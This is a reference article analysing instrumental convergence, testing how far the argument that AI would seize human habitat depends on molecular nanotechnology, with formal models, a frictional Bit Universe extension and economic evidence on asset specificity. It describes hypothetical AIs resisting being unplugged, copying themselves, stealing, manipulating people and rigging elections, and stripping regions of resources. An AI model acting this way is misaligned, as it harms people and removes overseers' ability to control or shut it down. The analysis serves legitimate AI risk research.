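# Instrumental convergence and resource acquisition by AI without nanotechnology

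## The resource argument and the technology often assumed behind it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Much of the case for catastrophic risk from advanced AI rests on it. On this view, even an AI with no hostility toward people could be dangerous, because almost any aim gives a capable machine a reason to gather resources, and people and the places they live in are resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the argument in papers from 2007 and 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated it as a thesis and named it in 2012. Many versions of the argument also assume a technology that could take any matter apart and rebuild it as something else. Nobody has built such a technology, and scientists disagree about whether anybody could, so it matters how much of the argument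 depends on it.

### Goals and the means to them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), uses plane tickets as an example. If one passenger is flying to her sister's wedding and another to a trade fair, someone who knew nothing about either of them could still have predicted that both would buy a ticket. They bought tickets to reach their destinations, not because they have a built-in urge to buy tickets. Similarly, a machine can gather resources without anyone having designed it to want them for their own sake.

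Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that some instrumental goals are convergent, in that reaching them would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine might care only about the decimals of pi, or the number of grains of sand on a particular beach. Convergence makes such machines somewhat predictable, because an observer who doesn't know a machine's final goal can still guess which instrumental goals it will pursue first.

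"A wide range" is vague, but Arbital offers a rough way to make it more precise. Let U be a utility function, which assigns a numerical score to each outcome, and let π* = argmax E[U | π] be the policy with the highest expected score. A class of strategies X is convergent if π* is in X for most choices of U. "Most" could mean that the best findable policy is in X for at least 90 percent of the computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as workable utility functions. This is a thought experiment, not an actual count, and the 90 percent threshold is arbitrary.

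The definition describes a default, so it allows exceptions. A person who treasures a particular oak will not fell it for timber, even if most other goals would favour doing so. A convergent strategy must also be more than merely helpful. A $20,000 ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but travellers do not converge on it because a $400 ticket would too. To show that a strategy is convergent, one has to show that nothing outside it does better for most goals, which is much easier for a general strategy than for a narrow one. "Acquire resources" is a good candidate, while "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is probably worse than some other method. Dismantling the living world for its materials is a narrower strategy than its proponents tend to notice. It may turn out to be the best method available, but that requires a separate argument.

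### The resource argument

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008, listed several things that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to do: model and improve themselves, turn their goals into explicit utility functions, guard those functions against tampering, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these "drives", meaning only tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

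Omohundro's favourite illustration was a chess-playing robot. In a talk on the paper (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), he predicted that without very careful design such a robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal. It would need no malice to do this, because it couldn't win games if it were switched off and could win more with more computing power.

All computation and physical action take space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). Arbital quotes Omohundro's statement that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources," so a system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to get more of them. This is also true of ordinary businesses, such as a bakery, and isn't alarming by itself. The alarm comes from Omohundro's further point in the talk that such a system has no particular reason to care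 whom it hurts in the process. It will lack that concern unless its designers have put it into its goals.

Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them because not doing so would interfere with nearly everything else they want. Bostrom also takes the argument further than Omohundro does with his chess robot. He thinks that even a superintelligence with no rivals could use more than the hardware it needs to run on. Extra matter and energy could go into faster computers, backup systems or perimeter defences, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Modest goals don't reliably prevent this. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less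 than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop unless something else it could do is worth more.

Bostrom concludes from this that an agent with an innocuous-sounding final goal would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove threats to itself if it could. He notes that humans might be threats and that "they certainly constitute physical resources."

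The best-known expression of this idea is older and comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in an Oxford collection on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ..." He was arguing that an AI's indifference to people is enough for it to kill them. He later put the argument in economic terms, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted in order to answer it (Caplan, 2016). There he argued that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever else the AI could have made from the same atoms.

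Taken literally, the argument concerns the atoms in human bodies, which are a tiny share of the matter on Earth. Eight billion people at about 60 kilograms each have a total mass of roughly 5 × 10^11 kilograms, less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass of about 6 × 10^24 kilograms. An AI that left them all alone would forgo almost nothing. If competition for materials is to lead to human extinction, the materials that matter must be the much larger stock of land, water and air that people depend on. Still, an agent that cares only about paperclips would take even the atoms in human bodies if extracting them used fewer resources than it gained.

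Yudkowsky answered that in 2008. His sentence comes from a passage about an AI that already has molecular nanotechnology, "or other rapid infrastructure", and can use it to rearrange all the matter in the solar system. He imagined that an AI might reach that point about a week after it could first predict how proteins fold, but he called this only a scenario he had thought up.

### Molecular nanotechnology

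Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for machines that would build large objects by placing atoms or molecules exactly. It goes back to the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made it famous. Its central device is the assembler, which would carry each molecule to its place rather than let molecules bump into one another in a liquid, as ordinary chemistry does. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), an exchange of letters, Drexler writes that assemblers would "guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision". In the more developed version of the proposal, a computer-controlled desktop factory would use conveyors and positioning arms of many sizes to join molecules into small parts and small parts into larger ones, and it could also make another factory.

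Drexler expected production to be extremely fast. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that looked into the subject in the mid-2010s, reproduces his list of expected capabilities, which includes assembling a one-kilogram object in under 10^4 seconds (a little less than three hours) and production systems that double their own capital stock in the same time. Forty doublings multiply a quantity by about a trillion, so at that rate a one-kilogram factory that never ran short of feedstock or energy would grow to a billion tonnes in under five days.

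To a machine that works molecule by molecule, all matter is one stock of raw material. A steel mill needs ore and a sawmill needs logs, but this machine could use its inputs in any form. A forest, a heap of coal and a person differ mostly in how their matter is arranged, and the machine would rearrange it. Bostrom's starkest scenarios depend on something like this. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* summarises one in which an AI whose goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved mathematical statement, turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer.

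Some AI scenarios assume a machine that can turn anything into anything, which goes beyond the Drexler proposal behind it. Chemistry cannot change one element into another, so no assembler could make iron from carbon. Drexler wrote in 1986 that his machines could not build everything that could exist, and he later told Open Philanthropy that the version he now defends, atomically precise manufacturing, does not include a "universal assembler".

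Whether the more modest machine is possible is still disputed. Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes. Smalley argued that the fingers of any manipulator would be too fat and too sticky to control every atom in a reaction. Drexler replied that his designs have no such fingers and instead use machinery to bring two reactive molecules together in the right position, much as enzymes do, which prevents most unwanted reactions. In the letters Baum introduced, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. He added that simply pushing molecules together will usually produce the wrong reaction, so an assembler could reliably make very few things. Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus. A review by the US National Academy of Sciences had identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations,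 but had concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or range of products of such systems.

Some people who worry about AI would rather leave nanotechnology out of the argument. In *For FAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a writer who designs arrangements of atoms for a living considered molecular nanotechnology less probable than human-level AI. The writer complained that including it makes the argument less credible for no benefit, since a smarter-than-human AI could take control by manipulating people, rigging elections and out-planning its opponents. One commenter agreed and added that nanotechnology had only ever been one example among a dozen powerful technologies that an AI might use.

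This seems right about how an AI might gain power, but not about what it could do with the planet afterwards. An AI that controlled every government on Earth would have the abilities of those governments, and no government can turn a forest into processors.

### Two claims that come apart

The resource argument, as people usually tell it, contains two claims. The first is that some resources, such as money and electricity, are broadly useful, meaning that they help with most final goals, whether or not anyone can turn them into other resources. The second is that resources are completely fungible, so any matter can become any resource. Fungibility is the degree to which one resource can be exchanged for another or turned into it.

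Omohundro's own examples mostly assume only that resources are broadly useful. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) returns to his chess robot, which seeks money for chess books and tutors, and more computing power for its algorithms. It ends up robbing banks and breaking into computers, but it does not take anything apart for materials. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) does mention atomic precision, listing "atomically precise physical structures" among the results of the drive toward efficiency. A system might work towards such structures once it has resources, but its reason for wanting resources in the first place does not depend on them.

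In other sources, the claims about resources and technology are harder to separate. Bostrom says that basic resources could serve almost any goal "with mature technology". The corresponding sentence in the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* is nearly identical but omits those three words. The assumption matters more in Arbital's entry, which considers whether trading with humans and respecting their property might be a convergent strategy. It rejects the idea on the ground that an unopposed paperclip maximizer could make 10^55 paperclips by spreading as far as possible and absorbing all the matter it can reach. Trade could not match that figure, but the figure depends on the maximizer being able to turn nearly everything it reaches into paperclips or the machinery for making them. If it had ordinary mines and factories, which use only some materials and pay for every tonne they process, the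 comparison between trading and taking would need to be redone.

If we assume only that resources are broadly useful, an AI with almost any goal would still have reason to want money, factories and power stations. Would it also have reason to take the land, water and air that people depend on, or to ruin them while acquiring other resources?

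## What the argument assumes about converting resources

The argument needs several premises to get from "resources are useful" to "the agent takes the land, water and air that people depend on", and accounts of the argument usually combine them. The list below states each premise separately, with a note beside those whose truth depends on what the agent can turn into what.

1. For most final goals, having more resources would help.
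2. An agent for which more resources would be useful will try to get them.
3. The agent does not run out of worthwhile uses for resources, even after using a planet's worth. *(Depends on conversion.)*
4. Human habitat consists largely of resources that the agent can use. *(Depends on conversion.)*
5. Taking those resources gains the agent more than it costs. *(Depends on conversion.)*
6. The agent's final goal gives human survival too little weight to outweigh that gain.
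7. Nobody can stop the agent.

The conclusion is that the agent takes the habitat, and people die.

If the agent had a machine that could turn any matter into any other using very few resources, the three marked premises would follow almost at once from the first. An agent that can use anything can use topsoil, and taking the topsoil would be worthwhile if converting it used up almost nothing. The agent would also have no surplus, because it could turn whatever it had too much of into whatever it was short of. This may be why the argument so often seems to have only one premise. Without the machine, each marked premise needs its own evidence, and the claim that habitat consists of usable resources becomes a matter of degree. Ordinary industry can use flat land for solar panels, river water for cooling and ore for metal, but it has no use for most of what is in a meadow.

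### Usefulness without conversion

The claim that resources help with most goals has the best support of the seven, and none of that support involves nanotechnology. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares the positions an agent could be in by the lotteries they offer, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. If a new position offers every lottery the old one did, plus every slight variation on those lotteries, an agent with any preferences at all does better there, because it can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It would even give something up or take some risk to get there, though how much depends on its goal. Tarsney suggests that more of an all-purpose resource, such as money, energy or computing power, can improve an agent's position in this way, but adds that this takes "quite a bit of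 idealization", since most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, reached a similar result by looking at options. Their agent moves between states that each carry a reward. Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. If the agent enters a state it can never leave, it collects that state's reward forever, which averages 1/2. If it can either stay put or move to one other state, it can choose the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping more options open. The proof doesn't involve matter or what anyone could make from it. They also conjecture, extrapolating from the theorems, that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence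 and power-seeking*, objects that they give little argument for this. Thorstad also distinguishes finding something useful from pursuing it, so pursuit has its own line in the list above.

### Bostrom's conditions

A short section of *The Superintelligent Will* gives the fullest defence of the claim that worthwhile uses for resources never run out. Bostrom ties the claim to technology, because a resource's value depends on its possible uses, and those depend on what the agent can build. The words "with mature technology" therefore matter a great deal to his argument.

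He also argues that acquiring more resources would take very little effort once an agent can build a von Neumann probe, a spaceship that repairs and copies itself. By building and launching one, the agent could collect the resources of much of the observable universe. It would then have reason to expand even if the extra resources were of little value to it. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use them to plan better and strengthen its defences.

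Both points assume cheap acquisition and cheap conversion. To see how much depends on this, let b(n) be the value to the agent of the nth unit of some resource, a the cost of acquiring a unit, and c the cost of converting it into something useful. The agent gains by taking the nth unit if

b(n) > a + c.

If a resource is broadly useful, b(n) is greater than zero for most goals. Acquisition continues without limit only if b(n) stays above a + c however large n becomes.

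An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips may keep checking that it has them. Suppose the first check is worth 1/2 to the agent, and each later check is worth half as much as the one before. (These numbers are made up, but Bostrom does assume that the benefits diminish steeply.) If each check uses resources worth 1/1,000, the agent stops after nine checks. If each uses resources worth a billionth, it stops after 29, so a millionfold reduction adds only twenty checks. The agent continues forever only if checks use nothing of value to it, or if the value of what they use keeps falling as fast as the value of the checks. Bostrom includes this condition in his footnote, where he says the agent could pursue resources without limit "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, values each paperclip as much as the last, so it continues as long as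 the next unit of material is worth at least as much to it as the resources needed to obtain and use it.

Bostrom also considers whether impatience would limit expansion. Suppose the agent values anything that arrives a year from now at a fraction d of its present worth. If it launches a probe in year t using resources worth C, and the probe brings in resources worth V s years later, the launch is worth d^t × (d^s × V − C) today. Whether this is positive does not depend on t, so if one launch is worthwhile, another is too a hundred million years later. Bostrom concludes that impatience won't stop expansion. But by the same formula, if d^s × V is less than C, no launch is ever worthwhile.

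Bostrom's strong conclusion concerns a superintelligent singleton, meaning an agent with no serious rivals that can decide global policy alone. He thinks such an agent would seek unlimited resources for an extremely wide range of final goals. By contrast, he writes that agents lacking the technology to acquire resources easily or to turn generic matter into useful infrastructure "may often find it not cost-effective" to invest anything in acquiring more. The same may be true of agents with equally powerful competitors, who may already have taken everything within reach. When Bostrom restates the thesis at the end of the paper, he reduces these conditions to the phrase "in many situations" and does not mention that easy conversion is a large part of what distinguishes those situations from others.

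If anything, the concession goes too far, because an agent that couldn't convert resources easily would still take those that were worth the effort. Mining companies have no molecular nanotechnology, but they open mines where the deposits are worth more than the cost of digging them out with ordinary machines.

If resources can be converted easily, and developing the technology to do so doesn't take too many resources, then an agent with no rivals and almost any goal has reason to acquire resources without limit. Bostrom argues in the same paper that better technology is itself a convergent goal, and that a singleton would probably find a use for molecular nanotechnology "or some alternative still more capable physical manufacturing technology". An agent that could not yet convert resources easily would therefore work towards being able to. But wanting a technology does not make it physically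 possible, and scientists still disagree about whether molecular nanotechnology is. Bostrom also lists reasons why a singleton might not develop a technology, such as that it would take more resources than it was worth. Until the technology arrived, the agent would have to carry out the research with resources it had obtained by ordinary means.

### Regions, resources and lunches

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to prove what an agent would do with a part of the world it doesn't care about. They were answering people such as the physicist Frank Tipler, who had claimed that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant.

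The model universe consists of n regions. At each step, region i is in some state sᵢ, and the agent chooses an action aᵢ that determines the region's next state. The agent also has a pool of resources. It divides some or all of the pool among the regions, and the set Rᵢ that it allocates to region i determines what it can do there. Each action then returns resources to the pool, possibly more or fewer than the agent allocated to that region. Regions affect one another only through the pool.

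A resource can be anything that makes an action available, including technology. To represent a smelter, for instance, a modeler would add a resource called "smelter" and an action that lets only its owner replace ore with metal. The model can therefore represent any conversion, but it includes only those that someone has added.

The agent's utility is U = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ), where sᵢ is the final state of region i, and the agent picks a feasible strategy that maximizes U. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same whatever state the region is in. If people live there, an indifferent agent places no value on helping or harming them, and it acts in their region only to get resources for use elsewhere.

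Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from the idea that resources are never detrimental, because they can only give an agent more freedom of action. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this is true when an agent gains new plans and all its old ones keep their value, since its best plan then cannot get worse. But acquiring resources usually takes time and can provoke a response from others, so the old plans may not keep their value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid this problem in their 2016 proofs by considering only acquisitions that involve no net loss to the agent, which they call lunches.

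The definitions are as follows:

- An action is *null* if it returns nothing beyond what the agent put in, so that the returned set lies inside Rᵢ.
- An action *preserves resources* if it returns everything the agent put in, so that the returned set contains Rᵢ.
- A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that preserves resources at every step and is non-null at least once.
- A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that requires no resources to begin with.
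- A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a strategy for the other regions if it uses only resources that the strategy leaves idle or has already assigned to the lunch's own region.

The paper's example of a cheap lunch is making solar panels, which takes a good deal of energy at first and returns it later. Strictly, the definition excludes this example, because each action must return everything that went into it by the next step, and the energy used to make a panel takes much longer to come back. A mine that burns diesel and yields copper doesn't qualify either, even if the copper is worth more, unless the diesel also comes back. Both examples can be repaired by making the steps long enough for the panel to return the energy used to make it, and by letting the agent sell copper and buy diesel within a step. These repairs are assumptions about the speed of conversion and the ease of exchange,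 so even this very general model is not quite neutral about either.

### The three theorems

By Theorem 1, if an agent is indifferent to region i, and some cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best strategies, then at least one best strategy includes a non-null action in region i. To prove this, Benson-Tilsen and Soares add the lunch to the original strategy. The lunch returns everything it uses, so the rest of the plan goes ahead as before, and the agent's total utility stays the same because it doesn't care what happens to region i. The theorem doesn't show that the agent would lose anything by staying out of the region.

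Theorem 2 gives conditions under which an agent has a positive reason to act in a region i that it is indifferent to. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region i, and let b be a strategy for those other regions that has utility U(b) > u but needs extra resources. If a compatible cheap lunch in region i supplies those resources, then every best strategy includes a non-null action there, because the agent gets U(b) plus a constant with the lunch and at most u plus the same constant without it.

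Theorem 3 extends Theorem 2 to an agent that cares about region i to a limited extent. Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of the region can make to the agent's utility. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds if U(b) > u + Δ. For example, if u is 100 and U(b) is 130, an agent with a Δ of at most 20 will act in the region. If Δ is 40, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent's choice depends on how gaining resources there would change the region.

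Theorem 2 has two substantive conditions. The agent must get more resources out of a region than it puts in, and it must have a use for the surplus. Neither condition requires matter to be interchangeable. For example, an AI that wants to compute digits of pi and is indifferent to a windy ridge with a village on it could build a turbine there. Over a time step of several years, the turbine would generate enough electricity to replace the steel, copper and fuel that went into it, and the rest of the electricity would run more processors. The AI would meet both conditions even though it cannot turn heather, rock or villagers into anything, so a proof that molecular nanotechnology is impossible would not change this result. If the ridge had no wind, ore or anything else worth the trip, the theorem would not imply that the AI has a reason to go there.

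The conclusion is also modest, because a non-null action is any action that brings the agent something it did not put in. One turbine is enough, and so is buying honey from the villagers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect agents to trade and cooperate as long as that brings in more resources than force would.

### The Bit Universe

The picture of an agent using up a whole region comes from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe example. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X. The 0s and 1s are ordered, and the Xs are disordered. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. The agent wants 1s and weights them by region, so region i contributes wᵢ times its number of 1s.

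Suppose, for example, that the world has two regions of four cells each. The agent wants 1s in region g, which starts as 0000, and is indifferent to region h, where people live. If it leaves h alone, it has to burn half of g to get the energy to flip the other half, and ends up with two 1s. If it burns all four bits in h, it can flip the whole of g and end up with four 1s. In the notation of Theorem 2, u is 2 and U(b) is 4.

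Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version. If the agent cares about all the other regions, and they contain at least m zeros at the start, then every best strategy burns all the bits in h, or all but one. This is because a strategy that leaves two bits in h unburned can be improved. If a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to flip that 0. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside h, because h alone had not supplied enough energy to flip all the zeros. It would have done better to burn a bit in h instead.

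The agent may change region h even if it cares about it. If w_h is positive, the agent still leaves at most one 0 there, because it can burn one of any two 0s to turn the other into a 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent does not leave region h alone, whatever its values are. This is slightly too strong, since a region that already consisted entirely of 1s and had the highest weight would survive untouched. But people who wanted some other arrangement of their bits would not get it.

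All of this depends on how the example treats conversion. Every ordered bit can be burned for one unit of energy, whatever pattern it belongs to. Burning needs no equipment and wastes nothing. The energy is available at once in any region, and because only the final state counts, the agent can take as many steps as it likes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares in effect treat every ordered part of the universe as interchangeable, a natural choice for a simple model of energy use. None of the three theorems requires this assumption. They would still hold if some bits could not be burned or if burning them used up energy, but the agent might then have reason to leave much of the region as it was.

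### From one action to a stripped region

In their discussion, Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that an agent with no preferences about a region "will strip that region of resources whenever doing so yields net resources". They prove only that, under the conditions of Theorem 2, the agent will do something there that brings in resources. The difference is easy to miss because earlier in the paper they define "seizing resources" as taking actions that enlarge the agent's pool of resources, which covers both putting up one turbine and removing all the topsoil.

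One could try to close the gap by dividing the ridge into square metres and applying Theorem 2 to each. If every square metre offers a cheap lunch, and the agent still has a use for the resources from the last one after collecting all the others, then every best strategy includes an action on every square metre. With fine enough divisions, little of the ridge would survive. The reasoning is valid, and it shows that an agent could in principle strip a region without nanotechnology. But it requires a cheap lunch on every part of the ridge, where Theorem 2 required only one somewhere on it. This amounts to assuming that habitat consists largely of usable resources and that they are worth taking. Both assumptions are true by construction in the Bit Universe, but they would have to be checked for an actual ridge.

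Benson-Tilsen and Soares recognise that there is a factual question here, but they say that anyone who thinks the agent would leave humans alone has to argue that the resources in the human region are not worth what it would take to strip them. They find this implausible, given how much energy the biosphere contains. They also reject the reply that there is far more energy in space, since an agent could take both. Within their model this is right if the agent has equipment to spare, because it would gain by using idle machines on any part of the Earth that yielded more than the work used up. But taking resources on Earth has to be compatible with the agent's main strategy. If every machine it owns is already gathering more in the asteroid belt, it has no reason to bring one back for a smaller return.

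Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds a gap at the same point in the argument but explains it by the agent's values. He thinks it unsurprising that an agent uses up things it doesn't care about, as he does with coffee beans every morning. He also accepts that an agent will sometimes move resources from one region to another, which most decision-makers do and should. A transfer large enough to disempower humanity permanently would be alarming, but the theorems do not show that such transfers are likely. Thorstad adds that designers could give the human region a large weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had argued that human preferences are complicated and that the agent's are unlikely to match them, in which case a large weight might only lead the agent to rebuild the region in a way people don't want. Even if Thorstad were entirely wrong about how much the agent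 would care, the question of conversion would remain, because an agent that cared nothing for people would still need to find their whole habitat worth the resources required to take it.

The model also leaves out harm that the agent causes without taking resources. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resource pool, so smoke never drifts between them, and a dam in one never dries up a river in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that independent regions are not entirely realistic, and Tarsney thinks that results based on such specific assumptions can give only limited support to a general thesis about instrumental convergence. Treating regions as independent makes the agent look safer than it would be. In the model, if the agent found nothing worth taking in region h and did nothing there, its work elsewhere could not harm the people living there, but on Earth its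 factories nearby could still make the region uninhabitable.

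## How partial, costly and slow conversion change the calculation

Suppose an AI wants to turn a supermarket into a data centre. It can keep the walls, the roof and the connection to the power grid, but it has no use for the bread ovens. Replacing the shelves with cooling equipment takes months and uses electricity, steel and machine time. The supermarket's fungibility is therefore better treated as a matter of degree, which depends on how much of it the AI can convert, what resources the conversion uses and how long it takes.

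Graded fungibility is the view that most resources are fungible to some degree, and that the degree depends on three quantities. The convertible share is the fraction of a stock that an agent can put to a new use. The conversion cost is what the agent spends to convert one unit, including losses. The conversion speed is how much the agent can convert in a given time. Ordinary industry scores well on some of these measures for some materials, while a machine that could quickly turn any matter into anything else at almost no cost would score perfectly on all three.

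### When conversion pays

Let a stock contain N units, of which the agent can convert a share s. Converting one unit returns r and costs c, both measured in the same thing, such as energy. Leaving aside what the agent spent on acquiring the stock, its net yield is

s × N × (r − c).

The agent could use the same machines and energy for something other than conversion. If their best other use would bring in w, converting a unit is worthwhile only if the net yield, r − c, is greater than both zero and w.

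This rule leaves out speed, which matters in its own right when the agent has a deadline or values later gains less than earlier ones. Otherwise, the agent loses nothing by working slowly unless it could put its machines to better use. A deadline might come from the goal itself (as many paperclips as possible by 2050) or from the agent's expectation that someone will switch it off. An agent that converts v units a year and has T years can convert at most v × T units, however large the convertible share is.

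Discounting can rule out a conversion, just as it can rule out launching a space probe. An agent that discounts gains by 5% a year benefits from a conversion that uses 0.4 units now and returns 1 unit in 17 years, because that return is worth about 0.418 units today (0.95^17). If the return takes 18 years, it is worth only about 0.397 units today, and the agent does better to leave the stock unconverted.

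Even a patient agent could reason like this. If its factories could be building more factories in the meantime, waiting means giving up whatever they would have built. At the fastest growth rates that Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, considers realistic for a fully automated economy, capital tied up in an unfinished building for two years could otherwise have multiplied several times over.

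### A Bit Universe with friction

The Bit Universe, in which an agent burns ordered bits for energy, is a convenient example for testing this. The extension below is this reference's own, not Benson-Tilsen and Soares's.

In the original model, the agent can burn every ordered bit, and burning uses no energy. Suppose instead that the agent can burn only 30 of the human region's 100 bits, and that each burn releases 1 unit of energy but uses 0.4. As before, the agent is indifferent to the human region and wants 1s elsewhere, where there are more than enough 0s to flip. Under the original rules, it would burn all 100 bits and gain 100 units. Under the new ones, it burns 30 and gains 30 × (1 − 0.4) = 18 units, and the other 70 bits survive despite its indifference.

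If a deadline leaves time for only 20 burns, the net gain falls to 12 and 80 bits remain. If each burn costs 1.1, the agent would lose 0.1 on each one, so it burns nothing.

If the conversion cost rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the agent's gain falls from 18 to 3, but the people in the region still lose 30 bits. They are no better off until the cost passes 1, at which point they keep everything. In real stocks, some parts are less costly to convert than others, so a rising cost would usually spare a little more at each step. But a high cost protects human habitat from an AI only if it exceeds the return, or if the AI has something better to do.

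Slowness by itself doesn't change which bits the agent burns in the original example, because the agent chooses when to stop. If each burn took a thousand steps, the agent would burn the same bits but take a thousand times as long. In the extended example, a slow agent with no deadline would still burn all 30.

Suppose the agent has only one burner, and an uninhabited region offers 50 bits at a net gain of 0.8 each. The agent burns those first. If it has time for 50 burns or fewer, it never touches the human region. If it has time for 60, it burns ten bits there, and with no deadline it burns all 30. A better opportunity elsewhere therefore delays the damage, and prevents it only if the agent runs out of time before it exhausts that opportunity.

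The example understates the harm partial conversion can do because, unlike its bits, the parts of a habitat depend on one another. A valley that keeps 70 percent of its matter may still lose all its inhabitants if the other 30 percent included the river.

### Substitution and specificity

Economists have two tools for describing imperfect fungibility. The first, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace another in production. If copper becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to aluminium, the elasticity is the percentage by which manufacturers reduce the ratio of copper to aluminium they use. It is zero for inputs that are useful only in fixed proportions, such as bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, and infinite for perfect substitutes.

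For an agent gathering resources, the elasticity of substitution determines what a surplus is worth. Suppose an AI has 100 units of electricity and 1 unit of computing hardware, and both matter equally to its output. If the elasticity is zero, the scarcer input limits output to 1. If it is 1, the standard formula gives the square root of their product, or 10. If it is infinite, output is their average, or 50.5. Doubling the electricity adds nothing to output in the first case, about 4 in the second and 50 in the third. An AI that already has plenty of power and cannot substitute it for hardware has no reason to build more solar panels until it has more processors.

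A machine that could make anything from anything would remove this limit by turning the spare electricity into hardware. But one material can substitute for another without being converted into it. No chemical process turns aluminium into copper, but aluminium also carries current. Binder notes that it has 61 percent of copper's conductivity for the same cross-section and a third of its density, so an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the area but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Philibert and Arndt (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* that it is a poorer substitute in compact equipment. Still, a copper shortage would hinder an AI much less than the lack of a chemical process for making copper might suggest.

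Asset specificity is the corresponding idea for equipment. The economist Oliver Williamson made it central to his explanation of why firms make some things themselves and buy others. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009), describes specific assets as ones that owners cannot move to other uses or users "without loss of productive value". A machine can be specific because of its design or location, and a worker's skills can be specific to one employer. *Asset Specificity* (Snyder, 2024), a set of course notes, measures specificity by how much value an asset loses when it moves to its next best use. If a press is worth $1 million stamping car doors and $350,000 stamping anything else, it loses 65 percent of its value when it moves.

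Losses that large are common. In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) followed the equipment from three aerospace plants in southern California that shut down after the Cold War. After adjusting for age, they found that it was worth an average of 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. One company bought a wind tunnel that could produce 270-mile-per-hour winds and rented it out to users such as bicycle helmet designers. The tunnel worked as well as ever, but most of its new users didn't need the high speeds that had made it valuable in aerospace.

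Kermani and Ma (2022), in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, found much the same across the American economy. They collected appraisals from about 400 corporate bankruptcies, which estimate what each firm's assets would fetch in an orderly sale lasting six months to a year. Property, plant and equipment would fetch 35 percent of book value in the average industry, 62 percent in transportation services and 24 percent in chemicals. Equipment fetched less if it was hard to move, made to order or quick to wear out. They estimate that equipment with none of these drawbacks would fetch about its full book value.

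These are sale prices, so they are only a rough guide to what an AI would lose by retooling a factory. Part of the discount comes from the difficulty of finding the right buyer, and an AI that controlled a whole industry wouldn't need one. It would also lose little by taking over a factory and continuing to make the same product. Kermani and Ma find that even the median bankrupt firm is worth about twice as much if it keeps operating as it is if sold in pieces. Ramey and Shapiro also warn against treating capital as useless outside its original industry, since the aerospace equipment they studied went to buyers in a wide range of trades.

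### Copper, from ore to common rock

Copper is a good physical test, because engineers know in some detail what it takes to extract it from rock of different qualities.

Copper in ore occurs as grains of copper minerals. A mine crushes and grinds the rock, separates the grains from the waste, usually by floating them off in a liquid, and sends the concentrated grains to a smelter. The concentrate is much the same whatever ore it came from, so the energy needed to smelt a tonne of copper barely depends on the grade, which is the percentage of copper in the ore. Mining and grinding take more energy per tonne of copper when the grade is lower, because halving the grade roughly doubles the rock that must be mined and ground.

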